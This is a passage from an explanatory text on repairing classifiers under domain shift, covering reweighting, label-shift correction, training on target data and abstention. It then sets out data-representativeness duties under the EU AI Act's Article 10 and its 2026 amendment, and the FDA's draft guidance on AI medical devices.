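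Reweighting can't correct for a change in a word's meaning. In the invented example, texts with "court" and no "inspector" are more common in the news than in novels, so each such novel excerpt gets a weight of 0.140 / 0.085 ≈ 1.6. But excerpts about crime and excerpts about royal courts get the same weight, because the model's input is the same for both. Crime therefore still makes up 8% of these excerpts after weighting, compared with 56% in the news. A model given the whole text could in principle do better, because it could give extra weight to the few novels with a modern trial.

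A different set of weights corrects label shift, where only the label frequencies change. Each item's weight is then the target share of its label divided by the source share. The method of Lipton, Wang and Smola estimates the target shares from a classifier's output on unlabelled items. With two labels, the estimated share of positives is

(share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate),

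with recall and the false positive rate measured on held-out source data. This works only if the items within each label look the same in both domains. The crime classifier flags 3% of news articles, so the formula gives (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02), or 3.6%. The true share of crime articles is 20%, and a correction based on 3.6% would make the classifier even less likely to find them.

### Other repairs

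| Repair | Needs | Can it handle concept shift? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Unlabelled target items | No | A few items may carry most of the weight |
| Training on labelled target data | Labelled target items | Yes | Cost of labelling |
| General model without task training | A clear description of the labels | Often | May not follow the annotators' conventions |
| Declining to answer | A reliable sign of likely errors | Only if the sign still works | People must handle the rest |

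Labelling target data and training on it is the most dependable repair, because the labels show what the inputs mean in the target domain. It recovered most of the performance lost in finding names in fiction and in detecting machine-written exam essays. Adapting a detector with only ten examples of each label gained much less. Further pretraining on unlabelled target text can also help.

Developers who have some labelled target data must decide how much to use the source corpus as well. Ben-David and colleagues study training that minimises

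α · (error on target items) + (1 − α) · (error on source items),

where α lies between 0 and 1. With little target data, a small α makes use of the larger source corpus. As target data grows, the best α rises, and beyond a certain point any use of the source corpus is harmful. In their analysis, that point is about k / A² labelled target items, where k measures how complex the available rules are and A is the total mismatch between the domains, including λ. With k = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values chosen to resemble their review data, it comes to about 3,130 items. At half the mismatch, it would take four times as many. Since the number comes from a loose bound, it is better to compare different values of α on held-out target items than to rely on the formula.

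Developers also need to set aside some labelled target items for testing, because training on target data can lower accuracy, as it did for some wildlife cameras.

A general language model given only instructions has no labelled source corpus to learn shortcuts from. Some strong models did well at classifying genres and detecting machine-written solutions with instructions alone, but ChatGPT did badly at marking names in Chinese web novels, partly because it didn't follow the annotators' conventions. General models also need far more computation than small classifiers. Their pretraining text is also a source domain, so they too need testing on labelled items from the target domain.

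Sometimes it is best for the system to pass an item to a person instead of answering. This works if the system can recognise the items it is likely to get wrong. Low confidence is the usual sign, but it can mislead after a domain change. The crime classifier is most confident about articles that contain "court" but not "inspector", which it labels "not crime" with 92% confidence. If it answered only for these and left the other 86% of articles to people, its accuracy on news would fall from 78% to 44%.

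Developers can instead use the domain classifier to have the system decline items that look unlike the training corpus. This catches new kinds of input but not familiar words with new meanings. If the training and target domains look very different, the system will decline nearly everything, including many items it would have classified correctly. Developers can use a labelled sample from the target domain to measure how many of the answers the system still gives are right and how much work is left for people.

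### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a suitable corpus for systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the rule as amended in July 2026, training, validation and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as free of errors and as complete as possible. The data must have suitable statistical properties, including for the people on whom the system will be used. They must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the purpose requires.

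The rule also covers testing data, so a good score on held-out data from an unsuitable source would not be enough. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases, state what they assume the data represent, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. Under *Recital 122* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting of use should count as meeting the requirement to account for that setting.

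The Act doesn't define a numerical test of representativeness, and a simple check of group sizes could miss serious faults. It allows developers to meet the requirements with a combination of datasets. A COVID-19 corpus assembled this way might have realistic proportions of adults and children, and of sick and healthy patients, even though every adult was sick and every child was healthy. The required search for biases and gaps should reveal this, but only if somebody compares the proportions of adults and children within each label.

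The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, available on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, postpones the Article 10 duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A camera-trap classifier or a program that finds names in novels would normally fall outside both groups.

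The amendment left the requirements on representative data and setting of use unchanged, but it may narrow where they apply. The Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Article 10, for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, and must set out the details by 2 August 2027. The amendment also removes machinery from the scope of the Act's main requirements, and machinery will get equivalent ones under its own law. A type of system on the market before the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly.

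A new Article 4a allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This could help with medical datasets that do not record such attributes, because nobody can check whether a corpus represents a group without knowing who belongs to it.

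### FDA guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what companies should submit for devices that use AI. The FDA released it as a draft in January 2025, and it was still a draft in July 2026. It is marked "Not for implementation", and its recommendations are not binding.

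The draft asks developers to consider whether the data for development, testing and monitoring are representative, and to measure performance in subgroups of the intended patients. It describes bias as a tendency to be systematically wrong, for example in certain healthcare settings, with certain input devices, or for patients of a certain age or sex. The FDA notes that many models rely on correlations "that may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms". The side markers and shoulder positions in the COVID-19 X-rays would be examples of such correlations.

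Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, reports that the draft recommends validating a device on data from sites that did not supply the training data. This would probably have exposed many of the COVID-19 detectors, but it would not catch a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as the chest tube in the collapsed-lung example. Companies should also describe how they collected and labelled both datasets, and they should not clean the test data, because cleaning it would make the test easier than real use.

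A device can also stop fitting its domain after approval, for instance when a hospital changes the equipment that supplies the device's images. The draft encourages companies to plan for this. They can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, then make those changes without a new application.

In April 2026, the trade news site MedTech Dive reported that Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, planned to finalise the guidance. She also said that developers are required to train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in those patients, which is firmer language than the draft's recommendations. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reports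 that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.
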